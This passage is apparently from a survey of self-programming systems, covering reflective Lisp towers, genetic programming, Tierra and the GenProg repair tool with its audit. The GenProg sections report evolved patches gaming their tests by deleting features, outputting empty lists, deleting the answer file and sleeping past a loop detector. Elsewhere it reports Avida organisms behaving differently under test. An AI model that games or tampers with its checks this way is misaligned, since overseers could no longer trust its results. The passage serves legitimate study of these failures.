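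Des Rivières preferred a version of G that moves up a level only when it has to. When it meets a reflective procedure, it constructs the state that the next level would have had if an interpreter had been running there all along. G drops back down when the level becomes boring again, but des Rivières thought it very difficult in general to tell when this is safe. User code that has run at a higher level may have left behind what he calls a "time bomb", a change with no effect until later, and G must not stop monitoring a level that could become interesting again. 3-Lisp avoids the problem because its interpreter is tail-recursive, meaning it does not accumulate records of its own as it passes from one procedure call to the next. Smith reports that the complete implementation took about 50 lines of 2-Lisp, the non-reflective language on which he based 3-Lisp.

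Wand and Friedman wanted a description of the tower that did not itself depend on reflection. They gave the interpreter a fourth item to carry, the metacontinuation, which represents the state of all the levels above. It behaves like a list whose first element is the continuation of the next level up and whose remainder covers the levels beyond:

tower(*n*) = continuation of level *n*, followed by tower(*n* + 1).

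The machine creates further interpreter levels only when a program needs them. In Brown, a user who exits level 0 gets a prompt at level 1, and exiting level 1 brings up a prompt at level 2. The machine has built only a finite number of levels at any point, no matter how many the user exits.

The tower therefore has a fixed core, G, which lies outside it. Programs can put their own code at any level of the tower but never reach G. Des Rivières lists other parts of the process that 3-Lisp does not expose: error detection and handling, input and output, and garbage collection, which reclaims unused memory. About 35 primitive procedures, such as addition, also run below anything the program can inspect. Thórisson and colleagues expected the regress to stop somewhere in any self-programming system, as it does here.

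The 3-Lisp interpreter passes the environment and the continuation along as objects, but not the program's memory, even though any procedure can change the structures stored there. Resuming an old continuation returns the program to an earlier point without restoring the data as they were then, so saved continuations do not provide rollback. Smith notes that a different dialect could pass the whole memory explicitly.

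### Extensions that call themselves

Most later languages let programs change only part of their interpreter. The Common Lisp Object System (CLOS) has a metaobject protocol, a set of procedures that govern how objects behave and that programmers can override. One of them reads an object's slots, which are named fields like those in Eurisko's units. The protocol exposes less of the interpreter than 3-Lisp did, but overriding its procedures could still make a program hang.

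Chiba, Kiczales and Lamping (1996), in *Avoiding Confusion in Metacircularity*, describe an extension that records every access to an object's slots. For example, a point has the slots *x* and *y*, and the extension adds a third, `history`, to hold the log. When a program reads *x*, the new reading procedure first adds an entry to the log. To do so it must fetch the log, which is also in a slot, so it calls itself. That call must also add an entry before it can return, so it fetches the log again, and the recursion never ends.

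The usual fix is a test that skips the recording when the slot is named `history`. Chiba and colleagues accept that this stops the loop, but they consider it ad hoc, hard to reason about and ineffective in general, because it leaves the cause in place. The system has one notion of a slot but needs two, one for slots that keep a history and one for the plain slots used to build them. The same confusion means that when a program lists a point's slots, the list includes `history`, and other programmers may start to rely on a detail that the extension's author meant to hide.

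Their remedy, the meta-helix, gives each level its own class. A `point` has *x* and *y*, and the `point*` behind it has plain slots for *x*, *y* and `history`. When a program reads *x* from a `point`, the system updates `history` and fetches the value of *x* in the corresponding `point*`. Reads and writes to the `point*` are not recorded, so the loop cannot start. Each further extension, such as one that stores the objects in a database, gets its own level. An earlier design by the same group had only one lower layer, made of numbered fields, so it did not have enough levels for two extensions at once.

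The meta-helix comes in two forms. In one, both objects exist while the program runs, and each `point` contains a reference to its `point*`. In the other, a translator rewrites the extended program into plain CLOS before the program starts. The translated version is easier to check because the running program contains only ordinary objects, but a self-programming system that used it could make changes only between runs. Neither form protects against an extension that its author has actually defined in terms of itself.

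An access history is a small audit log, so the example also applies to monitoring. A monitor that relies on the mechanism it monitors will end up monitoring itself. In *The Meta in Meta-object Architectures*, Denker, Suen and Ducasse report that such loops occur "even in simple cases". The danger is greatest when programmers alter core features of a language, since the code that makes the changes probably uses those features too. The paper's solution was again to represent the levels explicitly.

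### What inspection does to proofs

Separating the levels keeps a program running, but it does not show that a change was harmless. A programmer who replaces a slow procedure with a faster one would like to prove that the replacement does not change what the rest of the program does. Two expressions are observationally equivalent if swapping one for the other in any larger program never makes an observable difference. In most languages, `(+ 2 2)` and `4` are observationally equivalent.

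In Lisp, a fexpr is a procedure that receives its operand as unevaluated code. A fexpr that counts the symbols and numbers in its operand returns 3 for `(+ 2 2)` and 1 for `4`, so adding it to the language means the two expressions are no longer interchangeable. 3-Lisp's reflective procedures have the same power. Wand (1998) showed in *The Theory of Fexprs is Trivial* that two expressions in a small language with this power are equivalent if and only if they are identical apart from the names of their bound variables, which leaves no useful equivalences. This statement of the theorem comes from Kavvos (2017), *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*.

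The theorem concerns replacements that are safe in every program. It may still be possible to prove that a particular program, with all its parts known, works after a change. Kavvos goes further and concludes that the reflective tower has no useful semantic description. That seems too strong, since Wand and Friedman's account determines what a program in the tower will do.

The loss matters in practice for a self-programming system. If someone replaced the mail program's invoice rule with a longer rule that filed exactly the same messages, the day's filing would stay the same, but the editing rule would produce different new rules from it. A proof that the two rules file messages identically therefore does not show that the rules produced from them will do so.

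*Guarded Realization Semantics* (2026) describes the conflict in general terms. Suppose a theory counts two different programs, P and Q, as equivalent because they behave alike, and lets either replace the other in any context. Suppose also that the language can quote a program, turning it into data, and that inspecting the data can tell any two programs apart. Quoting and inspecting P and Q must then give equivalent results by the first assumption and different results by the second. To avoid this contradiction, the paper proposes either treating code and behavior as separate kinds of thing or arranging quotation in levels.

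Kavvos develops the first remedy with types, which are labels that restrict what a program may do with a value. Code(A) is the type of code that produces a value of type A. A program can run code, which turns a Code(A) into an A, and it can combine the code of a function with the code of an argument. It cannot recover the code behind an arbitrary value, which was the step that caused the trouble. A program can even obtain a copy of its own source code, but editing the copy does not change the original.

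*Fexprs as the basis of Lisp function application* (Shutt, 2010) kept fexprs and changed the theory used to reason about them. In Shutt's calculi, an expression remains data until something explicitly calls for its evaluation, and useful equations hold between evaluations. Two different pieces of source text are still not interchangeable where a fexpr might read them.

*Contextual MetaML* (Yin, Murawski and Ong, 2026) shows how much a restricted language can retain. Programs in the language build, store and run pieces of code, and its types track any variables that a piece of code still needs. One example generates a specialized procedure for each power. Given 3, it produces code that computes 1 × *x* × *x* × *x*, without the loop in the general version. Yin and colleagues prove that the generator is equivalent to the original procedure. In their model, the surrounding program has access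 to functions and pieces of code only through names. It can run them but not inspect them, so it cannot tell the loop from the multiplication.

### Correction and undo in Interlisp

When nobody can prove in advance that a change is harmless, people need to be able to reverse it. In 1970, BBN-Lisp, the forerunner of Interlisp, gained both a feature that made changes automatically and a way to undo them. *The Medley Interlisp Project*, by Young, Masinter and colleagues, a group that includes original Interlisp developers, describes both features.

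Warren Teitelman designed the Do-What-I-Mean system (DWIM) to take over when a program hit an error. If the error looked like a simple slip, DWIM corrected what the programmer had typed, noted the change and let the program continue. It measured the distance between the error and each possible correction, and if the distance was above a threshold, it stopped and asked for permission. Teitelman reasoned that a person's time is worth more than a computer's.

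DWIM selected its own changes, but only within the narrow task of guessing what a programmer had meant. Its evaluator was weak because a correction can be close to the original and still be wrong. If a program used the variables `rate1` and `rate2`, and the programmer typed `rate3` but forgot to define it, replacing it with `rate2` would remove the error message and leave a wrong calculation. The threshold would not prevent this, since it sent distant guesses to a person and applied close ones automatically. The programmer could then learn of the change only from the note DWIM left.

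BBN-Lisp also kept a history of the user's operations and the changes each had made, and its UNDO command could reverse any of them, in any order. After six changes, a user could undo the first and keep the other five. Restoring the mail program's nightly copy, by contrast, also discards every good change made since. But undoing a single change safely requires knowing which later changes depended on it. If the first operation set a tax rate and the fourth used it to calculate a bill, undoing the first restores the old rate but leaves the bill calculated at the new one.

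On Xerox's later D-Machines, developers wrote the whole system in Interlisp, including the operating system and the debugger, and users could modify any of it without leaving the language. Presumably they could also modify the code that recorded the history UNDO relied on, so that history needed the same protection as the mail program's saved copies.

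## Genetic programming and digital evolution

Genetic programming changes programs at random and uses a score to decide which changes survive, whereas in the reflective Lisps a programmer chose every change. John Koza established the method in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It is part of digital evolution, a wider field in which researchers set up copying, variation and selection inside a computer.

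### One generation, step by step

Genetic programming usually represents a program as a tree. The inner nodes are functions such as + and ×, and the leaves are inputs and constants. The tree for *x*² + 1, for example, has + at the top, with the constant 1 on one branch and × on the other, and two leaves marked *x* below the ×. Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, describe the standard algorithm:

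1. Build a population of random trees from a fixed set of functions and leaves.
2. Run each program on a set of test inputs and compute its fitness, a number that measures how close its behavior comes to the goal.
3. Select parents at random, giving fitter programs a better chance. The most common method draws a few programs at random and takes the best of them.
4. Produce offspring. Crossover copies one parent and replaces a random part of its tree with a random part of the other parent's. Mutation replaces a random part with newly generated code. Some programs pass to the next generation unchanged.
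5. Repeat from step 2 until a program is good enough or the generations run out.

Poli and colleagues work through a run with only four programs. The target is the formula *x*² + *x* + 1 for values of *x* between −1 and 1. The programs may use addition, subtraction, multiplication and a protected form of division that returns 1 when the divisor is 0. Fitness is the total error at 21 evenly spaced values of *x*, so lower is better. The four random programs are equivalent to these formulas:

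| Program | Total error |
|---|---|
| *x* + 1 | 7.7 |
| *x*² + 1 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 17.98 |
| *x* | 28.7 |

The first program is wrong by *x*² at each point, and the 21 errors add up to 7.7. To make the next generation, the algorithm copies this program unchanged. It then mutates the third program, 2 + 0, by replacing the 2 with *x* ÷ *x*. The new program always returns 1, and the error falls to 11.0. A crossover between *x* + 1 and *x* produces another *x*, which is the worse of the two parents. A second crossover starts from *x* × *x* + 1 and replaces one *x* with *x* + 1. The offspring computes (*x* + 1) × *x* + 1, which equals *x*² + *x* + 1, so its error is zero.

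Such luck is rare. Poli and colleagues recommend populations of at least 500 and usually expect to need 10 to 50 generations. But the example shows how the method gets around the credit-assignment problem in Friedberg's machine. The algorithm does not grade the individual parts of a program. A useful part spreads because the programs that contain it do well, but a useless part can also spread if it is in a good program.

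### Three degrees of self-change

In Koza's standard form, a fixed outer loop makes all the changes.

In autoconstructive evolution, developed by Lee Spector, programs construct their own offspring, so the method of variation is part of the evolving code and can itself evolve. Spector and Robinson described an early system, Pushpop, in *Genetic Programming and Autoconstructive Evolution with the Push Programming Language*. Pushpop's language, Push, lets programs handle code as data, and an instruction that lacks the inputs it needs does nothing. Pushpop could solve only simple problems, such as finding the formula 5*x*² + *x* − 2. Its programs could use one another's code while computing their answers, which often made it hard to understand how a solution worked.

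Autoconstruction typically fails when a program scores reasonably well but produces only exact copies of itself. Its descendants soon fill the population, and since they too can produce only copies, evolution stops. Spector, McPhee and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction*, prevented this in their system, AutoDoG, by adding a test that the programs could not alter. The loop selects two parents and runs one of them, which can read and edit the code of both to build a child. The loop then has the child produce several temporary offspring. These must differ from one another and from the child, and their differences from the child must not all be the same size. If the child fails the test, a new random program replaces it, and if that fails too, an empty program does.

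AutoDoG solved a harder problem than earlier autoconstructive systems had. The task was to print a text with every space replaced by a line break and to count the remaining characters. AutoDoG succeeded in about 5 to 10% of runs, whereas the best earlier methods, which used variation rules written by people, had succeeded in about 50%. Controlling their own variation had therefore not yet made the programs better at the task. In the one successful run that Spector and colleagues analyzed in detail, the solution descended from a random program that the loop's fixed rule had inserted in generation 91, after another program failed the test.

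Tierra went further in one respect, because its programs copied themselves without any task or fitness function. The biologist Thomas Ray wrote a program of 80 machine instructions and placed it in a simulated computer. Ray (1991) explains in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that the program finds the markers at its beginning and end, subtracts one position from the other to get its length, and requests a block of memory of that size. It copies itself into the block one instruction at a time and then releases the copy as an independent program. The system flips a bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied and makes other random errors. Programs compete for memory and processor time, and the only evaluation is whether a program reproduces before the system removes it.

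Avida, a later platform, also runs programs that copy themselves, but such programs do not necessarily control how their copies vary. Spector and colleagues note that Avida's programs generally make exact copies, which an outside process then mutates. Ray found, however, that some of Tierra's programs copied so sloppily that they moved pieces of code between one another, which was enough to keep evolution going with the random errors switched off.

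### Bloat

In the early 1990s, researchers noticed that the average size of programs in a genetic programming run often began to grow rapidly after some generations, with little or no improvement in fitness. This growth, called bloat, makes programs slower to run and harder to read, which weakens one of the main safety advantages of older self-programming systems, their readability. It may also make programs less reliable on new inputs. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) links a higher size limit to a larger set of possible formulas, and so to a greater risk of fitting chance patterns in the training data.

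An equation that Poli and McPhee derived narrows down the possible causes. Under the usual forms of crossover, the expected average size in the next generation is

E[*μ*(*t* + 1)] = Σ ℓ × *p*(ℓ, *t*),

where ℓ is a program size and *p*(ℓ, *t*) is the probability that selection picks a program of that size in generation *t*. Suppose half the programs have 10 nodes and half have 30, for an average of 20. If selection picks the larger ones 60% of the time, the expected average rises to 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = 22. Crossover removes as much code as it inserts on average, so sustained growth must come from selection favoring larger programs.

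There are several explanations for why it does:

- Useless code protects useful code. If all 10 nodes of a program matter, any change to a node affects something that matters. If the program also carries 90 useless nodes, a random change hits a useful one only a tenth of the time. Its offspring are more likely to work as well as it did.
- Useless code tends to sit in small branches near the leaves. Crossover can remove such a branch without harm, but the branch it inserts is usually larger. The harmless changes therefore tend to be additions.
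- Above a certain size, the share of programs with any given fitness hardly varies with length. There are far more long programs than short ones, so a search finds more long ones that are equally good.
- Crossover produces many tiny programs, which are too small to solve the problem. Selection discards them generation after generation, and the average size rises.

These explanations are compatible, and none is generally accepted. *Node Preservation and its Effect on Crossover in Cartesian Genetic Programming* (2025) still lists several theories. Growth also doesn't require a bias toward adding code. In experiments reported in *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025), programs written as lists of instructions kept growing even though the edits added and removed instructions equally often.

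The simplest remedy is to limit program size or depth, but a common way of enforcing the limit fills the population with programs just under it. When an offspring exceeds the limit, many systems discard it and put a copy of its parent in the next generation. Programs close to the limit produce oversized offspring most often, so they get the most unaltered copies. Poli and colleagues recommend giving the oversized offspring a fitness of zero or retrying the operation. Cartesian genetic programming avoids the problem by encoding every program at a fixed length.

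Another remedy, parsimony pressure, subtracts a penalty for size from the score. If *f* is a program's original fitness, with higher values better, and ℓ is its size, selection uses *f* − *c*ℓ, where *c* sets the strength of the penalty. With *c* = 0.01, a program with a fitness of 52 and 120 nodes beats one with a fitness of 50 and 20 nodes, by 50.8 to 49.8. With *c* = 0.05, the smaller program wins by 49 to 46. If *c* is too low, bloat continues, and if it is too high, the search can satisfy the penalty with tiny programs that do nothing useful.

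Poli and McPhee therefore recalculated *c* in every generation by dividing the covariance of size and fitness by the variance of size. On a standard logic problem, this held the average size near its starting value for 500 generations, with a little drift. Variants made the average size follow targets the researchers chose, including a wave. Other methods use randomness, such as one that gives zero fitness to randomly chosen programs of above-average length. Naik and Dabhi, in *Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming*, compared four ways of controlling size on six problems and found that the best choice depended on the problem. Adding the random method to one of the others improved that method's results.

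Selection over a few generations favors whatever keeps offspring similar to their successful parents, and the protective effect of useless code is one example. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that when researchers let mutation rates evolve, expecting better results, the rates fell to zero. Most mutations do harm, so a lineage without them does better for a while, but it can no longer improve. The self-copying programs that Spector had to ban also did well because their offspring stayed similar to them. A self-programming system can therefore come to resist change even if nothing in it represents a wish to stay the same.

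### High scores for the wrong behavior

Lehman and colleagues collected researchers' first-hand accounts of surprising results in digital evolution, many of which are cases of specification gaming. In 1994, for example, Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures, made of connected blocks, that could travel across land. He scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures that evolved were tall and rigid, and they gained speed by falling over, some with an added somersault. To prevent this, Sims had to let each creature settle before he started measuring.

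Peter Krcah later tried to evolve creatures that jumped. He first measured the greatest height reached by a creature's center of gravity, and some creatures scored well by being motionless towers. He then measured how far the block that had started lowest rose above the ground. Some of the new creatures were very tall and scored nearly ten times better. When Krcah watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot high into the air without a jump. Like the Traveller organizers, Krcah had replaced one loophole with another, which he could not have seen from the improved score alone.

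In other cases, the flaw was in the software that computed the result. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that brakes aircraft as they land on a carrier. It was supposed to stop the aircraft quickly but smoothly, so the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Solutions with near-perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They produced forces too large for the simulator to store, so the value overflowed to zero and the simulator recorded no stress for what would have been a disastrous landing. Poli and colleagues warn that many programming languages let such overflows pass without an error message.

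In a 1997 programming contest at the University of Texas at Austin, a student's evolved player won games by crashing its opponents' software. The game was five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, and success was measured by the number of wins. The player learned to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game. A limit on the evolved player's own memory would not have prevented this, because the memory it exhausted belonged to other programs.

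A separate test can also fail. In one Avida study, organisms evolved to behave differently during testing than in normal operation, so the test did not eliminate the ones it was meant to remove.

These stories show that such failures occur, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising anecdotes and chose 32 of the 90 submissions, so the sample excludes uneventful runs. It also excludes gaming that nobody noticed. Journal papers are biased in the other direction, because they usually present the final, successful experiment and leave out earlier failures. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often their results surprise them. They believe the most common source of surprise is probably a gap between what a researcher wants and what the fitness function rewards.

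### What the limits held back and what they let through

Ray worried that self-copying programs written in a real computer's machine code might evolve into viruses that would be hard to eradicate. He therefore designed a virtual computer, which existed only as software and had its own machine language. Tierra's programs were just data to the real computer. A description of the project in the Ars Electronica festival's archive calls the virtual computer "effectively a containment facility".

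The virtual computer also restricted what a program could do inside it. Its instruction set had only 32 instructions, and none could specify an exact memory address. To jump to another piece of code, a program gave a short pattern, and the system searched nearby memory for the matching one. In most runs, the memory held 60,000 instructions. Programs took turns running for short time slices. When memory was about 80% full, a routine that Ray called the reaper began removing programs, generally the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

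Genetic programming has similar limits. Programs can use only the functions the designer provides, and the loop caps the number of generations and often the size of the code. AutoDoG allowed at most 800 genes, and in the run that Spector and colleagues analyzed, the largest programs stayed at that cap for about 50 generations. The fitness function is also outside the evolving code. This separation is harder to maintain for evolved patches to real software, because they may run with access to the files that the score depends on.

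The creatures and controllers in the four gaming cases exploited their fitness functions without changing them, because the functions already rewarded the wrong thing or relied on faulty software. Containment also depends on correct software. A program in Tierra could escape only through a fault in the virtual computer, and Lehman and colleagues devote an entire category of their collection to faults in simulators and games that evolution exploited.

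Limits on resources did not keep the populations healthy either. In two of Ray's runs, the average program grew about tenfold while the error rate stayed the same, and eventually the whole population died. At one error per 1,000 to 2,500 copied instructions, an 80-instruction program copies itself perfectly more than 90% of the time. A 1,400-instruction program, at the upper end of the size range just before the collapse, averages 0.6 to 1.4 errors per copy. The last programs in memory produced offspring that could not reproduce.

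The most instructive gap was in Tierra's memory protection. A program could write only to its own block of memory and the block it had requested for its offspring, but it could read and execute code anywhere. Ray traces the first parasites to a single flipped bit in the ancestor, which turned the marker for its copying procedure into the marker for its end. The altered program measured its length as 45 instructions instead of 80 and copied only those 45, leaving out the copying procedure. When the short offspring tried to copy itself, the system searched for the missing procedure, found it in a neighbor, and ran it there. Parasites reproduced faster than their hosts because they had less to copy. When hosts became scarce, parasites could no longer find the procedure and their numbers fell.

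Some programs then evolved resistance to the parasites, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Hyper-parasites also evolved, which took over the parasites' processor time. When a parasite called a hyper-parasite's copying procedure, the procedure kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own location and size with the hyper-parasite's. The parasite's processor then made copies of the hyper-parasite. A reflective procedure in 3-Lisp can likewise discard the rest of the program that called it. In both cases, a program that runs code it does not control has no guarantee of getting control back.

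The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction without overwriting any of their code, so write protection did not prevent it. Ray could have stopped both by preventing programs from executing one another's code, but he allowed it because he wanted programs to find ways of exploiting one another that he had not thought of.

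## Automated program repair by evolutionary search

Genetic programming usually starts from random code, but it can also start from faulty human-written software. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced a method that evolves versions of an existing program until one no longer has the fault. The tool, GenProg, changes other programs but not itself, so it is non-recursive optimization in Yampolskiy's sense. But its developers later connected it to web servers, and a server that patches itself after an attack is a self-programming system. In both cases the evaluator was mainly a test suite, as it often is for today's self-editing coding agents.

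### How GenProg searches for a patch

*GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) describes the search in detail. The user supplies a C program, a test that fails because of the fault, and a few tests that pass. The passing tests represent the behavior a patch must preserve.

GenProg first records which statements each test executes. A statement that only the failing test executes gets a weight of 1. One that a passing test also executes gets 0.01 or 0, depending on the settings. Statements that the failing test never executes get 0, so the search doesn't change them. Mutation picks statements according to these weights and either deletes the statement, inserts another one after it, or swaps it with another. GenProg takes the inserted statements from elsewhere in the same program instead of writing new ones, because its developers assumed that a program that omits a check in one place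 probably performs it correctly in another.

Each variant then gets a score:

fitness = (originally passing tests that it passes) + 10 × (originally failing tests that it passes).

GenProg keeps 40 variants of a program at a time, for at most 10 generations per setting. A variant that does not compile scores 0. GenProg stops when a variant passes every test, then removes edits the tests do not require. On 16 programs, an average of 77% of trials produced a patch, in about six minutes each.

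### Passing every test by deleting a feature

One of the 16 programs was nullhttpd, a small web server. Browsers use GET requests to fetch pages from a server and POST requests to send it data. The server did not check the length declared in a POST request, so an attacker could declare a negative length, overwrite part of the server's memory and take control. Suppose the test suite has five passing tests, none of which uses POST, and one failing test that sends the attack and checks whether the server still works afterwards.

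| Version of the server | Ordinary tests passed | Attack test | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | fails | 5 |
| POST feature deleted | 5 | passes | 15 |
| Length check added | 5 | passes | 15 |

The last two versions get the same score, and the deletion is easier to find. The search only has to remove the right statement, whereas for a proper repair it has to pick a suitable check from all the statements in the program. When Le Goues and colleagues ran GenProg without a POST test, it disabled POST entirely.

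A sixth test that sends an ordinary POST request helps in two ways. The version without POST now scores 15 out of 16. The weight of the statements that handle ordinary POST requests also drops from 1 to 0.01 or 0, so the search rarely changes them. With POST among its tests, GenProg found a five-line patch that sent the data through another part of the server, which already checked the length.

### Patching a server after an attack

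Le Goues and colleagues also built a prototype in which no person had to start the search or approve the patch. An intrusion detector, trained on 534,109 earlier requests, gave each new request a score from 0 (anomalous) to 1 (normal). When a request scored too low, the system suspended the server and started GenProg. GenProg used the suspicious request as the failing test and the server's standard tests as the passing ones. The system could install a successful patch immediately. If GenProg found none in time, the system was designed to block identical requests and alert an operator.

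The researchers tested the arrangement by replaying recorded traffic from a university department. Two web servers, nullhttpd and lighttpd, received 138,226 requests, and a room-booking application written in PHP received 12,375. A request counted as successful only if the reply was exactly right and arrived on time. If there were one attack a day and no service during the repair, less than 8% of a day's requests would be lost during the search.

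The patched web servers then handled as many requests as before. The patch to php disabled the replacement of single characters in text, but few requests depended on that. The booking application used this kind of replacement in a few places to neutralize dangerous characters in database queries. It stayed safe because it also called a second function for the same purpose, which another application might not have done.

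The three patched programs also failed no additional tests on 100,000 randomly generated requests, and the patches stopped ten new variants of each attack. Before its patch, lighttpd had been vulnerable to nine of the ten variants used against it.

The detector made no mistakes on this traffic, so the researchers simulated false alarms. They took three legitimate requests with some of the lowest scores and had GenProg "repair" nullhttpd against them. One patch made the server report success in the header of an error message. Another removed an instruction telling browsers not to store a page. GenProg found no patch for the third request, because it was almost identical to one that the server had to answer correctly in the standard tests. The tests thus protected the server from false alarms only where they covered the affected behavior. *Moving Target Defenses in the Helix Self-Regenerative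 Architecture* describes a later closed-loop system in which attack sensors triggered repairs by GenProg.

### The audit of the 105 defects

In a larger study, also from 2012, GenProg's developers reported repairing 55 of 105 defects in large open-source programs. Qi, Long and colleagues applied the study's 414 patches and compared the programs' outputs with the correct ones in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). Only 110 patches, covering 18 defects, passed the tests that GenProg had supposedly used to select them, and 5 patches, covering 2 defects, were correct.

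Most of the discrepancy came from weak tests in two programs. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, a number a program returns when it finishes, normally 0 if nothing went wrong. A patched program could produce the wrong image, or none, and still pass. Of the 155 libtiff patches, 137 did not produce correct output.

The other program was the php interpreter, whose developers had written their test script in php. GenProg ran this script on the patched interpreter, so a patch could change how the test script behaved. GenProg's code also wrongly counted some crashes of the script as successes. Only 29 of the 196 php patches passed when Qi and colleagues ran the tests properly. The test script should have been in the fixed core, but it depended on the code that GenProg was editing.

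Of the 110 patches that did pass, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as removing a block of code or making a function return early. Qi and colleagues therefore built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and compared it with GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. RSRepair uses random search instead of evolution. AE is deterministic and skips candidates it identifies as equivalent to earlier ones, using the results so far to choose what to test next.

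| Tool | Defects reported repaired | Defects with a patch that passes | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

Some deletions were dangerous. One libtiff defect was a faulty check for integer overflow, and the generated patches removed the check. This reopened an old security hole through which a remote attacker could run code. A patch for the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files.

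Qi and colleagues then corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added tests for those, it produced none. Better tests stopped the wrong patches but didn't lead the search to correct ones, likely because correct patches were mostly outside the range of edits GenProg could make, and because most defects had only one failing test, so the score couldn't show whether a variant was getting closer to a fix. According to *Automated Program Repair*, a later lecture on GenProg, about 99% of candidates have identical test results.

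Long and Rinard, two of the four auditors, had developed rival repair tools, which gave them an interest in the outcome. But for each wrong patch they analyzed, the auditors published a test that exposes it, so others can check the verdicts. They also point out that 36 of the 105 "defects" were deliberate changes to what a program does, which makes a low success rate less surprising. They cite a separate study of Java programs, in which researchers judged only 8 of 42 passing patches undoubtedly correct.

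Human programmers often work well with tests this thin because they know what the program is for and want to fix it. A search selects patches using only the tests, and it tries many candidates. Suppose one wrong patch in 100 passes a test suite. A GenProg run can try about 400 variants. If they were all wrong and independent of one another, the chance that at least one would pass would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 98%.

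### Empty lists and deleted answers

*Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a conference talk by one of GenProg's developers, described the php problem two years before the audit. GenProg's "fix" made the program always crash, which registered as a pass. The talk is also a source close to two stories that Lehman and colleagues later retold.

In the first, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked only that the output was in sorted order. GenProg's patch exploited this weak test by making the program always output an empty list, which is never out of order. In the second, the tests compared the program's output with a file of correct answers called trusted-output.txt. The patch deleted that file and output nothing, which is a case of reward tampering.

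Weimer also lists candidates that did damage outside the program under repair. Some shut down the command shell that had started them. Others used so much memory that the operating system killed GenProg, and some sent developers so much email that Amazon's cloud service warned the team about spam. Some candidates slept forever, which got past a check that detected infinite loops by processor use. A time limit would have caught those, and Le Goues and colleagues recommend using one with a sandbox. Weimer advises people who write tests to ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass.

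### Patches that fail on new tests

A patch can pass sound, properly run tests and still be wrong on other inputs, a problem called patch overfitting. Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) measured it in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, using 998 faulty versions of six small programs, written by students in an introductory course. For each assignment, the instructor wrote one test suite from the requirements, and an automatic tool generated most of a second, independent suite from a model solution. GenProg used the first suite to find patches, and the researchers used the second only to evaluate them.

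GenProg patched about 60% of the programs that initially failed some of the instructor's tests. The median patch passed 75% of the held-out tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, patches were at least as likely to break other behavior as to repair it.

One assignment asked for the median of three numbers. When GenProg used the automatically generated suite instead, its patch contained a rule equivalent to "if the second number is smaller than the first, return the third." Only one of the six tests, with the input 2, 0, 1, had a second number smaller than the first, and its third number happened to be the median. For 6, 2, 8, the patched program returned 8 instead of 6, although the student's faulty program had returned the correct answer.

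The students' own final versions also overfitted, and the difference from the tools was not statistically significant. Smith and colleagues found that removing unnecessary edits from a patch did not reduce overfitting, and that taking a majority vote among several patches helped very little. Tests that covered more of the program's behavior reduced it. Le, Thung and colleagues (2018) also found overfitting in tools that derive patches from logical constraints, so the problem is not limited to evolutionary search.

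### Replies and later remedies

GenProg's developers had never claimed that passing the tests guaranteed a correct program. In their 2012 paper, they warned that patches might remove functionality if there were too few tests, and they described GenProg as an aid to human developers, not a replacement. Weimer described the quality of a repair as the minimum of the quality of the technique and the quality of the test suite. The audit fits this formula, since stronger tests left GenProg with no patches. In 2019, Weimer, Nguyen and Le Goues gave a retrospective talk, *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*.

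In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) regard GenProg's main contribution as proof that a computer could generate useful patches for nontrivial bugs. The audit weakens that claim if "useful" means correct. The claim is easier to defend if a patch can be useful as a diagnosis, because Qi and colleagues found that even Kali's wrong patches often identified the exact line that needed to change.

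A patch used that way needs a person to review it, and reviewers can miss errors too. In an earlier study, developers answered questions about how easy GenProg's patches were to maintain. Qi and colleagues found no indication that any of the developers had noticed the patches were wrong, although the study had not asked them to look for errors.

Other remedies give the search information beyond test results. Prophet, a tool by Long and Rinard, learns what successful human patches have in common and tries the most promising candidates first. It found correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects, compared with GenProg's 2. ClearView learns which conditions hold during a program's normal operation and patches the running program when an attack violates one of them. In a trial with ten security holes in the Firefox browser, its patches blocked attacks on nine, and Qi and colleagues judged at least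 four of those patches correct.

Researchers have also tried to filter out overfitted patches automatically. *A Systematic Literature Review on Large Language Models for Automated Program Repair* (2024) describes PatchZero, which uses a language model to label each passing patch "correct" or "overfitting". This adds a second evaluator, which can also make mistakes.

Language models can now write patches too, and they aren't limited to copying existing statements. But *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) lists overfitting to the test suite as a persistent risk, along with patches that suppress a symptom without meeting the specification. It also notes that the models' flexibility increases the number of plausible but wrong patches. Gains from feeding test results back to the model depend on the quality of the tests and the number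 of retries, and each retry gives a wrong patch another chance to pass.

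## Soar: what happens when a system keeps adding rules

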